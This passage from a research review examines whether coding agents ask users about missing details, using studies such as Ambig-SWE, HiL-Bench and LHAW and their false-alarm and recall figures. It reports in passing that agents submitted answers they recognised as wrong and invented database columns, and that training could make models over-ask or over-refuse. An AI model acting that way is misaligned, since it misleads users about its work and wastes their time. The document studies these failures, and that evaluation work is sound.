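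More searching can't close every gap in the model's knowledge of a codebase. *Learning from Execution* (2026), a study of code for private libraries, found that even with perfect retrieval of the documentation, models mainly learned which functions to use, but not how to use them correctly. More searching can also add similar but unhelpful code, which lowered pass rates in Gu and colleagues' experiment. A second search should therefore look for a specific missing item where possible. Some gaps appear only once an agent has started exploring the project, so a single check before generation can't catch them all.

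The harness must also decide when to stop searching and ask the developer. Qin and Xie's figures allow a rough estimate of whether more searching could help. In their mix of 345 answerable requests and 50 outside issues, the project contains something useful in 87% of cases. If an agent's search succeeds on 73% of the answerable requests, there is still a 65% chance after one failure that the project contains something useful. If an embedding search then fails too, the chance falls to 42%, and asking becomes more attractive. This calculation assumes that the harness can recognise a failed search, but a search nearly always returns some files, so the harness has to detect that they are the wrong ones.

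## GitHub issues with the details removed

How often a coding agent should interrupt its user depends partly on how often real requests are incomplete. Some of the best evidence comes from GitHub, a site where developers host projects and report problems as *issues*. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, collects resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets an issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass tests written for the real fix.

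### How many issues leave something out

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench issues. Three developers rated each issue from 0 to 3 for how underspecified it was, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. That rating was 2 or 3 for 38.3% of the issues, which meant they were too underspecified to be a fair test.

One of the issues reports that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called "copy", but doesn't specify whether the setting should be fixed or removed. The project's developers decided to phase it out and show users a warning, and the test requires the exact wording of that warning. They chose the wording in a discussion the agent can't see, so the agent couldn't find it by searching the project.

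The 38.3% figure is a high estimate because it uses the most severe of the three reviewers' ratings. If the reviewers had judged independently, each would have flagged only about 15% of the issues, since 1 − 0.85³ is about 0.39. Their judgements probably overlapped, so the typical reviewer probably flagged between 15% and 38%. GitHub issues also differ from requests to a coding agent, because people write them for maintainers who already know the project and can reply with questions. Still, even 15% is above the 2% and 10% used in the earlier examples.

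OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 issues that none of the three reviewers had flagged. It became a standard test of coding agents, but OpenAI withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 18.8%, or about 26 problems, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

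The company also found that models from three developers had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. In one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes for Django, a web framework, that a later version had introduced the parameter. On this benchmark, a model can therefore fill in missing details from memory, which it couldn't do with a company's private code.

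Newer benchmarks have incomplete descriptions too. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later found flaws in it, including underspecified prompts, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, classed 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE as underspecified, even though people had written the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. TestJack counts a task as underspecified if the prompt leaves out a requirement and most of the models that pass the official tests skip it.

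### Making complete issues incomplete

These reviews estimate how common gaps are, but they don't show whether an agent would notice them. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) was an early test of this, using HumanEval's short problems with descriptions altered by hand to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The models wrote code anyway in more than 60% of their responses. An agent built on GPT-3.5 to encourage questions asked them more often, by 59 percentage points, but its rate of good questions rose by only 5 points.

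Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, applied this kind of test to whole projects. They started with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which they assumed to be complete, and asked GPT-4o to write a short summary of each that conveyed the general problem but was too abstract for a coding agent to solve it. The summaries contained, on average, about 18% of the words in the full issues, and usually left out code snippets and error messages.

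The agents worked in OpenHands, an open-source harness that lets a model edit files and run commands. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent receives the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent receives only the summary and can't ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent receives the summary and can question a simulated user.

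GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue, the developers' discussion and the names of the files that needed changing. Its instructions were to answer from this material, and to reply that it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there.

In one case, the summary described a method that failed on a certain kind of input but left out its name. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the name and got it. On another issue, Llama 3.1 asked about "known workarounds or temporary fixes", and the simulated user had no information to give.

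Summaries like these leave out more than most naturally underspecified issues do. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with issues that OpenAI's reviewers had marked as underspecified, and found that the real issues had more error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem. Some real issues were just as vague, such as a two-sentence request for a new way to print a mathematical function. But using real underspecified issues would have left the researchers with no complete versions to compare against.

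### What the answers were worth

The first experiment required the agents to ask questions, so it measured how much the answers helped rather than whether the agents noticed that information was missing. All six models solved significantly more issues in the interaction condition than in the hidden condition, with a relative gain of up to 74%. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

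Asking more questions did not necessarily yield much more information. Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but their estimated information gain was almost the same, at 0.171 and 0.179. Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated this gain by measuring how far the answers moved an embedding of what the agent knew. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the project first and ask about what they couldn't find, while Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, including about details that were in the code.

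Some of the questions were about which files to change, something an agent should be able to work out from the project. DeepSeek-v2 obtained file names on 31% of issues and solved 13% of those, compared with 5% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of issues when it obtained file names and 61% when it didn't. The issues in each group differed, so the answers may not explain the whole gap. Still, the same question may be a false alarm from a strong agent but justified from a weak one that can't find the file. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a follow-up led by Vijayvargiya, looks more closely at which kinds of missing information affect success.

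### How often the agents asked when they should

In the second experiment, each agent received either the full issue or the summary, at random, and could choose whether to ask questions. Asking about a full issue counted as a false positive, and not asking about a summary counted as a false negative. Because the test included full issues, it measured false positives directly, which many tests of clarification do not.

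Vijayvargiya and colleagues also varied the instructions. The neutral version told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to carry on without unnecessary questions. The moderate version told it to check carefully for missing details and skip questions only if it was "absolutely sure" it had everything. The strong version added that success depended on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

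The table lists accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, in that order, as percentages. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

| Model | Neutral: accuracy / FP / FN | Moderate: accuracy / FP / FN | Strong: accuracy / FP / FN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 / 8 / 44 | 74 / 10 / 42 | 89 / 3 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 / 0 / 81 | 84 / 24 / 9 | 76 / 36 / 10 |
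| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 / 0 / 97 | 57 / 2 / 90 | 63 / 6 / 66 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 / 30 / 31 | 57 / 8 / 83 | 51 / 4 / 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 / 46 / 57 | 47 / 95 / 9 | 52 / 93 / 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 / 0 / 100 | 50 / 0 / 100 | 50 / 0 / 100 |

About half the issues were complete, so an agent that never asked would score about 50%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions, although it was one of the strongest coding models in the group.

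Claude Sonnet 3.5 shows the trade-off most clearly. Switching from the neutral to the moderate wording cut its missed gaps from 81% to 9% but raised its false alarms from 0% to 24%. The strong wording raised false alarms to 36% without catching any more gaps, so the moderate wording was better than the strong one for this model, whichever error matters more.

The wording changed how often Llama 3.1 asked questions, but not how well it distinguished the summaries from the full issues. Under the neutral wording, it asked questions for about 43% of the summaries and 46% of the full issues. Under the strong wording, those rates rose to about 94% and 93%. Its recall more than doubled because it asked questions in nearly every case, whether or not details had been removed.

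For Claude Sonnet 4, stronger wording reduced both kinds of error, with false alarms falling from 8% to 3% and missed gaps from 44% to 18%. DeepSeek-v2, unlike the others, asked less as the encouragement grew. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction tuned on one model will have the same effect on another, even one from the same company.

### What the error rates would mean for a user

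If only 10% of a developer's requests were incomplete and the error rates stayed the same, 75% of the flags from Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong wording would be justified, as would 30% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate wording. If only 2% were incomplete, the figures would fall to 36% and 7%.

Even Claude Sonnet 3.5's false alarms could be worth accepting. With the costs assumed earlier, a justified question saves 43 minutes (48 minutes of prevented loss, minus 5 for the question) and a needless one wastes 5. Switching from the neutral to the moderate wording catches another 72% of the gaps and adds false alarms on 24% of the complete requests. If g is the share of requests that are incomplete, the switch saves time when

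0.72 × 43 × g > 0.24 × 5 × (1 − g),

which is true if g is above about 4%. If a reviewer's judgement of GitHub issues is any guide, many projects are above that level. The calculation allows one question per flag, though, and the agents in the first experiment typically asked several.

The error rates may be too high or too low. A summary with a fifth of the original's words is obviously missing detail, so an agent could do well here by asking for clarification whenever a request is short and vague. That strategy wouldn't help when a detailed description of a date parser leaves out one fallback value. Claude Sonnet 4's 18% false negative rate is therefore probably lower than it would be if each issue were missing only one detail.

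In some of the cases counted as missed gaps, however, the agent may have had good reason not to ask. An agent can sometimes recover the missing context by reproducing the fault from the summary and finding the cause in the code, or it may remember the answer. On an issue about two-digit years in dates, Qwen 3 Coder had only the summary and asked nothing. It used its knowledge of internet standards to decide that the existing cut-off year was wrong, and its solution was correct. The experiment also counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the project and then asked on its fourth turn would count as not asking.

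OpenAI's later audit showed that some of the supposedly complete issues also lacked requirements. An agent that asked about a missing requirement in one of them would be right, but would be marked as raising a false alarm. This probably has little effect on the results, because the audit found only about 26 such issues among the 500, and their descriptions often gave an agent no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

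### Giving detection to a separate agent

The agents in these experiments had to look for gaps while doing the programming. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried separating the two jobs in *Ask or Assume?*, using shortened SWE-bench Verified issues. An *intent agent* read the record of the work so far and decided whether information was missing, while a main agent explored the project and edited the code. For comparison, they had a single agent check for missing information at every turn and ask the user about any gap it found.

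With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the split system solved 69.4% of the tasks and the single agent solved 61.2%, a difference of 41 tasks out of 500. An agent given the same shortened issues but unable to ask questions solved 54.8%. A post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports similar results for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, with 69.4% for the split system and 61.6% for the single agent.

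The split seems to have made the system ask earlier. According to the blog, 44% of the single agent's questions came late in the work, when it had presumably already committed to an approach. The split system asked 42% of its questions early and 43% in the middle. One plausible reason for the gain is that an agent writing code may not stop to reconsider what the user wanted. Another is that the second agent adds computation, and a single agent with the same extra computation might have closed some of the gap.

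The blog also gives success rates for tasks where the split system asked a question and tasks where it didn't. The table shows the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, converted to numbers of tasks.

| Tasks solved | Split system asked (344 tasks) | Split system did not ask (156 tasks) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that could not ask | 153 (44%) | 121 (78%) | 274 (55%) |
| Split system | 227 (66%) | 120 (77%) | 347 (69%) |

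The system mostly asked nothing on tasks that an agent could solve without asking, and its questions helped on the others. This is good evidence that it wasn't choosing at random when to ask, but it may have been responding to a task's difficulty rather than to missing information. It also failed 36 of the tasks on which it asked nothing, and we can't tell from these figures how many of those it would have solved with the full issue.

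The system asked the simulated user about 1,050 questions, an average of 3.06 for each task where it asked any, and solved 74 more of those tasks than the agent that couldn't ask. That is roughly 14 questions for each extra solution. At five minutes each, they would take 71 minutes, more than the 60 minutes assumed earlier for a wrong guess, although several questions asked together would probably take less time than if asked separately. With Kimi K2.6, the system asked questions on 87% of the tasks, with an average of 8.71 per task, and solved the same share overall.

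### The missing false alarm rate

Edwards and Schuster describe the split system as well calibrated. They wrote "well-calibrated uncertainty" in the first version of the abstract and changed it to "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior" in a later version. The later wording fits better because the results concern when the system asks, not calibration in the usual sense.

However, the asking rates appear to cover only shortened issues. Before turning the system on, a user would need to know how many questions it asks when the issue is complete, and Llama's results in *Ambig-SWE* show why. A system that asks questions on 69% of incomplete issues could do so on 5% or 65% of complete ones, and the success rates would be much the same, since answers to needless questions rarely make a program worse.

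*CONTRA*, which presents a competing method, tested the split design with four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a set that does include complete tasks. The set has 80 complete programming problems and 419 underspecified ones, each listed with the questions it calls for. On average, the split system had a precision of 33% (the share of its questions that matched a listed question it had not already asked) and a recall of 24% (the share of listed questions it asked). Simply prompting the same models to either ask questions or write code gave a precision of 42% and a recall of 19%.

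In this test, the intent agent found somewhat more of the gaps but asked a larger share of unhelpful questions. With GPT-5.5, recall rose from 15% to 20% while precision fell from 59% to 34%. The scoring is stricter than in *Ambig-SWE*, because a question about a real gap counts as wrong if the gap isn't on the list. The problems are also self-contained, so the intent agent had no project to explore and less of a record to read, which may have removed much of its advantage. The results also come from a competitor and don't include a separate false alarm rate for the split system on the 80 complete tasks.

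*CONTRA* reports how often two ordinary harnesses running the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked questions on complete tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked at least one question on 4 of the 80 tasks, and OpenHands on 26. OpenHands asked only slightly more of the needed questions, 8.4% compared with 6.3%. *Ambig-SWE* also used OpenHands, so some of the false alarms it recorded may be due to the harness rather than the models.

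## Coding agents that may ask a person for help

The summaries in *Ambig-SWE* were so short that an agent could often tell from the request alone that detail was missing. In longer tasks, an agent may discover a gap only after opening the right file or looking at the data. HiL-Bench, which the data and evaluation company Scale AI published in April 2026, tests whether agents notice such gaps while they work and ask a person about them.

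### Planting the gaps

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues built *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 existing tasks. Half are from SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents resolve issues in large software projects. The other half are from BIRD, in which agents answer questions about databases by writing SQL. The team chose tasks that the strongest models could usually solve. Trained annotators then removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information from each task by changing the request, the project's code, or the database and its documentation. This produced 1,131 gaps of three types, an average of 3.8 per task.

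| Type of gap | Share | Software example | SQL example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The request doesn't give the value a parser should return when it fails | The question asks about "quick" pit stops but sets no time limit |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The program must handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it or rewriting it in a standard form | "Countries in the Middle East" could cover different lists of countries |
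| Contradictory information | 22% | One requirement gives administrators a special privilege, and another source denies it | The question asks about northern California but names schools in the south |

The gap in the parser example is the same kind as the missing fallback value in the date parser. But Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it no more than 5% of the time without asking. The date parser would not have qualified, because a model that guesses None is right 40% of the time. Annotators couldn't use common defaults, such as port 8080, as the missing information, because a developer could guess them. The answer also had to be absent from everything the agent could read, and at least one model had to solve the task close to 90% of the time when it had all the information.

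These rules make the results easier to interpret, since an agent that doesn't ask will almost certainly fail. They also make the benchmark unlike ordinary work, where an agent can fill many gaps by reading the project or making a sensible guess.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

One of the SQL questions refers to the "overall" rating of a school. The ambiguity becomes apparent only when the agent opens the database, which has seven similarly labelled rating columns and nothing to show which one the user means.

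To find out how many gaps were like this, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL questions and a way to ask about them, but no access to the database or its documentation. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements are often in the question itself.

This is a problem for any method that judges the request before the work starts. Even an accurate hidden-state probe, like those described earlier, can't detect a confusion between columns the model hasn't seen yet. The experiment covered only one model and SQL, and an agent that can't open the database may behave differently in other ways too. But the drop is large enough to suggest that an agent should check for missing information repeatedly as it works, as Edwards and Schuster's intent agent does.

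### The simulated person

An agent asks for help by calling a tool named ask_human with a question. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the question with a list of the gaps deliberately planted in the task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing information, such as the exact value. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

Judged against human annotators, the judging model was right 97% of the time when it accepted a question, and it accepted 91% of the questions that it should have. At that acceptance rate, an agent that asked a good question about each of four gaps would get all four answers at the first attempt only 69% of the time. The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but it has little reason to after being told that the question was irrelevant.

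A real person would respond differently from the tool. The tool rejects questions that are too broad, and if one question covers two gaps, it answers only one. A colleague might explain both, or mention a third that the agent hadn't noticed. The tool also rejects reasonable questions about anything that isn't on the list, while a colleague could reply that either option is fine. So a question counted as "irrelevant" in these results may still have been reasonable.

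According to the leaderboard page for Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should use the tool for asking that person when it can't find something in its environment.

### Scoring the questions

Elfeki and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of its questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

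Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%. The harmonic mean is much lower:

Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%.

An agent therefore can't get a good score by asking about everything. If it had found the same four gaps with six questions, it would have scored 73%.

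The formula also implies a rule for when to ask. If each relevant question resolves a different gap, Ask-F1 simplifies to 2h/(n + k), where h is the number of gaps resolved, n the number of questions and k the number of gaps. In the example, this is 8/55. One more question raises the score, on average, if its chance of resolving another gap is above h/(n + k), which is half the current score. This threshold is 15% for an agent scoring 30% and 40% for an agent scoring 80%.

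A user would want the threshold for asking to depend on how much time a question takes and how much time a mistake wastes, as in the earlier rule c/(rL). Ask-F1 includes neither, so the agent with the higher score doesn't always save the user more time.

### What the agents missed

The agents ran in SWE-agent, an open-source research harness. Elfeki and colleagues tested each model with all the necessary information supplied, and again with some of it missing but the ask_human tool available. The table gives the results as percentages, and its two columns for tasks solved show pass@3 (success in any of three attempts).

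| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved with gaps and ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
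| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text gives slightly different numbers for the best results with ask_human, 38% on SQL and 12% on software.

All four models did far worse when they had to ask. Even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on SQL and from 69.1% to 9.4% on software. But the drop is partly due to the benchmark's design, because an agent normally can't complete a task unless it resolves every gap. Claude resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the SQL tasks, which had about four each. If it had the same independent chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in 0.612⁴, or 14%, of attempts. It would then succeed in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of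 tasks, close to the actual 39.3%. An agent that resolved 90% of the gaps would still miss at least one in about a third of its attempts.

Recall is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how well the models detect missing information. On software tasks, every model's recall was poor, at 36% or less. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common engineering practice that they fill gaps with confident guesses. In a database, a term like "quick pit stop" may be easier to recognise as needing a definition.

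The software results also show why it helps to look at precision and recall separately. GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude (35.6% versus 29.9%) because its questions were more often relevant, but Claude resolved more of the gaps and solved more of the tasks. Claude asked an average of 4.7 questions per task, about 3.5 of them irrelevant, while GPT-5.4 asked 1.8 in total. A developer's choice between them would depend on how disruptive interruptions are.

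Scores for slightly newer models suggest that recall can improve quickly. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task and GPT-5.4 resolved 25%, while both had a precision of 53%. GPT-5.5 also solved 29% of the tasks, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. The Claude models' scores changed much less. Scale AI gives 24.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 27.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, each with a margin of about five points, so the difference could be chance. No scores seem to be available for models released since June 2026, and current models may do considerably better.

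### How the agents failed

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed by forming a wrong belief early and building on it. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but searched for any badge. In another, the model wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience" even though the documentation stated that the database had no such column. A question tool makes little difference to an agent this confident in its interpretation, because it has no reason to ask.

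The ask_human tool had a larger effect on Gemini in SQL tasks. Without it, 56% of Gemini's tool-use failures happened because it never made a necessary call, such as running the query. With ask_human available, that fell to 18%, but more of the remaining failures came from calls with wrong details. Gemini's questions were also often too broad to get an answer.

In a shorter account for the company's blog, *HiL-Bench* (2026), Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's "alignment" failures (pursuing the wrong goal or making something up), the model recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. They interpret this as a sign that Claude detects uncertainty without resolving it.

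The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 45% represents only 9 of 20 SQL runs, all in which Claude had no way to ask questions. When Claude could ask, it was 8 of 20, or 40%. Under the same conditions, 12 of 34 such failures by GPT-5.3-Codex (35%) involved submitting work despite clear evidence that it was wrong. So this problem was not unique to Claude, although Claude was the only model in the manual review that explicitly said a task was infeasible.

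Still, a harness might use such doubts, which Kirichenko and colleagues also found in models' reasoning. Searching the reasoning for statements that the agent is stuck might reveal some cases of missing information even when the agent doesn't ask for help, though nobody has measured how many false alarms this would produce.

### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also tested whether training could improve a model's questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score had three parts:

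- **+0.3** for each question that targets a planted gap.
- **−0.1** for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one the tool has already answered.
- **A coverage bonus** at the end, equal to the share of the task's gaps that the model found.

On a task with four gaps, each newly found gap is worth 0.3 plus a quarter of the coverage bonus, or 0.55 in total. If a question has probability q of finding a gap, its expected reward is

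0.55q − 0.1(1 − q),

which is positive when q is above about 15%. This is close to the 10% threshold in the earlier example of when a question is worth its cost. The agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five gaps would get 1.2 for its good questions, lose 4.6 for the others and gain 0.8 for coverage, a total of −2.6. An agent that asked nothing would get zero. None of the three parts depends on whether the finished program works.

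The team trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks. They kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before → after | Solved before → after (pass@3) |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% → 46% | 11% → 24% |
| Software | 4% → 21% | 1% → 7% |

The questions improved greatly, especially on SQL. The gains in tasks solved are less certain because the test sets are small. With 30 tasks, the increase is about four tasks on SQL and about two on software. Even after training, the model solved few of the software tasks.

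Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. The model trained only on software reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on SQL, and the one trained only on SQL reached about 12% on software. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, instead of learning rules about databases or code. That may be right, but two simpler lessons would also carry over between the two kinds of task. The model could have learned to phrase its questions more precisely, because the tool accepts only specific ones, or it could have learned that tasks in this benchmark always have something missing.

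The second possibility matters most for users. Every training task lacked necessary information, so the model never saw a task where it was best to ask nothing. Training a model to ask could therefore make it interrupt users too often, much as training on abstention led some models to refuse too often. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because every test task lacked necessary information too.

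In Scale AI's blog post, Elfeki and colleagues describe poor help-seeking as a training problem, not a capability problem. Scale AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The results support the more limited claim that a modest amount of training can make one mid-sized model ask noticeably better questions when information is missing.

### What instructions can change

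Most developers can change the instructions of the model they use but can't retrain it. In *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up from May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial and open-source harnesses, including Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1.

With default instructions, the agents rarely asked anything. Codex, Claude Code and Antigravity each have a tool for asking the user questions, but some of the harnesses strongly discourage or prevent its use once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. OpenAI's instructions for independent execution in Codex, described earlier, are one example. On HiL-Bench, where most gaps in the SQL tasks appear only after the agent starts exploring, a rule like that can badly hurt performance.

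Trinh and colleagues then gave the agents a detailed guide to when and how to ask, while also repeating the advice in the system prompt and adding the benchmark's ask_human tool alongside the harness's own. They also tried different wordings of the guide. With a version stating that the agent "MUST ask" and would fail the task if it didn't, the share of tasks Codex solved rose from 7% to 53%, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7.

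Claude Code responded much less to the same wording, which added only 0.9 questions per attempt. It solved 12% of tasks, up from 3% with its default settings, and the best version of the instructions brought it to 15%. The usual instructions let an agent skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer, while a stricter version said that even an implicit answer in the code was not good enough. The stricter version helped Claude Code more, raising its pass rate by 22% in relative terms. Codex gained nothing from it because it was already asking about as much as it could.

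These results don't isolate the effect of wording, because the tuned agents also had an extra tool. Trinh and colleagues found that agents used the added tool much more effectively than the built-in ones. A developer who copied only the instructions might therefore see a smaller improvement.

The harness seems to matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of the benchmark's tasks in SWE-agent, compared with 7% in Codex with default settings and 53% after tuning. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.7% in SWE-agent, nearly twice as many as in the best version of Claude Code. These comparisons assume that the follow-up used a similar mix of tasks, but a different mix alone is unlikely to explain such large differences. A benchmark score for a model's willingness to ask is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in a particular product.

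Trinh and colleagues report that changes to a harness could substantially improve either precision or recall, and that missed gaps remained the main weakness. Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt. If its tasks had the benchmark's average of 3.8 gaps, at most 3.8 of those questions could each have resolved a different gap. By this rough estimate of its precision, at least roughly one question in five was irrelevant or a repeat. The true share was probably higher, because Codex still missed gaps on many tasks.

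### When nothing is missing

Every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps in its information, so an agent that assumes something is missing will always be right. Precision on the benchmark therefore measures how well an agent targets its questions when information is missing, but not how often it would interrupt a user who had supplied enough information.

The full-information condition could have provided that figure, because it used the same tasks with nothing missing, so any question would have been a false alarm. But Elfeki and colleagues report question counts only for the tasks with gaps. They used the full-information runs to measure how many tasks the models could solve.

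The missing figure, the number of questions the agent asks on tasks without gaps, makes a great difference. Suppose a developer gives the tuned Codex agent 1,000 tasks, and 100 of them have gaps like those in the benchmark. At 4.7 questions each, it would ask 470 questions on those 100 tasks, at most about 377 of which could each resolve a different gap. If it asked an average of 0.5 questions on each of the other 900 tasks, that would add 450 questions, and up to 41% of all its questions would be useful. If it asked 4.7 on those tasks too, it would ask 4,700 questions in total, and no more than 8% would be useful. At five minutes each, the questions on tasks without gaps would take the developer about 38 hours in the first case and over 350 in the second, but HiL-Bench would give the agent the same score in both.

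Some of the instructions that worked best on HiL-Bench seem likely to cause false alarms elsewhere. Telling Claude Code to ignore implicit answers in the project does no harm on the benchmark, because the annotators made sure that none of the planted gaps had an answer there. In ordinary work, an existing test or configuration file often contains the answer. An agent following this instruction would ask for the date parser's fallback value even if every other parser in the project returned None.

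In tests with complete tasks, such as those in *Ambig-SWE* and *CONTRA*, false alarm rates vary widely between models and harnesses, so we can't assume that these tuned agents would have a low rate. HiL-Bench could measure it directly by including the original SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD tasks, with the same instructions and the same ask_human tool. Training on a mix of complete and incomplete tasks could also reward a model for finishing without a question when it already has the information it needs.

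## Choosing the questions worth an interruption

In HiL-Bench, an agent that leaves any gap unresolved will almost certainly fail. Many gaps in ordinary requests do less harm, so an agent that asks about all of them will waste some of its user's time. It could avoid many of these unnecessary questions by first estimating how much each answer would change the result.

### Deleting a detail and rerunning the task

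The most direct way to find out whether a detail matters is to delete it and see whether agents still succeed. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, built a test of this kind at Scale AI from tasks that take an agent many steps. A language model divides a complete request into separate details and rates each one from 0 to 1 for criticality (how much damage a wrong guess would do) and guessability (how easily an agent could work it out). It ranks the details by

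criticality × (1 − guessability).

The team then deletes one or two details and has agents attempt the shortened task several times. The results put each gap in one of three classes:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end differently.
- **Benign:** every attempt reaches the same successful result.

Pu and colleagues discard a shortened request if it has become a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a valid request for all users. A real user could easily forget the age range, and the agent would have no reason to suspect it, so the benchmark excludes one of the hardest kinds of omission to detect.

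The final set has 285 tasks, of which 121 are critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common each class is in real requests. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of software tools) and TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated software company).

A simulated user answered questions about the deleted details. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts and the percentage of attempts in which the agent asked a question.

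| Tasks and model | Solved, full request | Solved, gap and no questions | Solved, gap and questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
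| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

On MCP-Atlas, asking questions recovered 43% to 67% of the lost success, depending on the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, only GPT-5.2 gained much, probably because the other models rarely asked. On TheAgentCompany, every model gained 4 to 7 percentage points.

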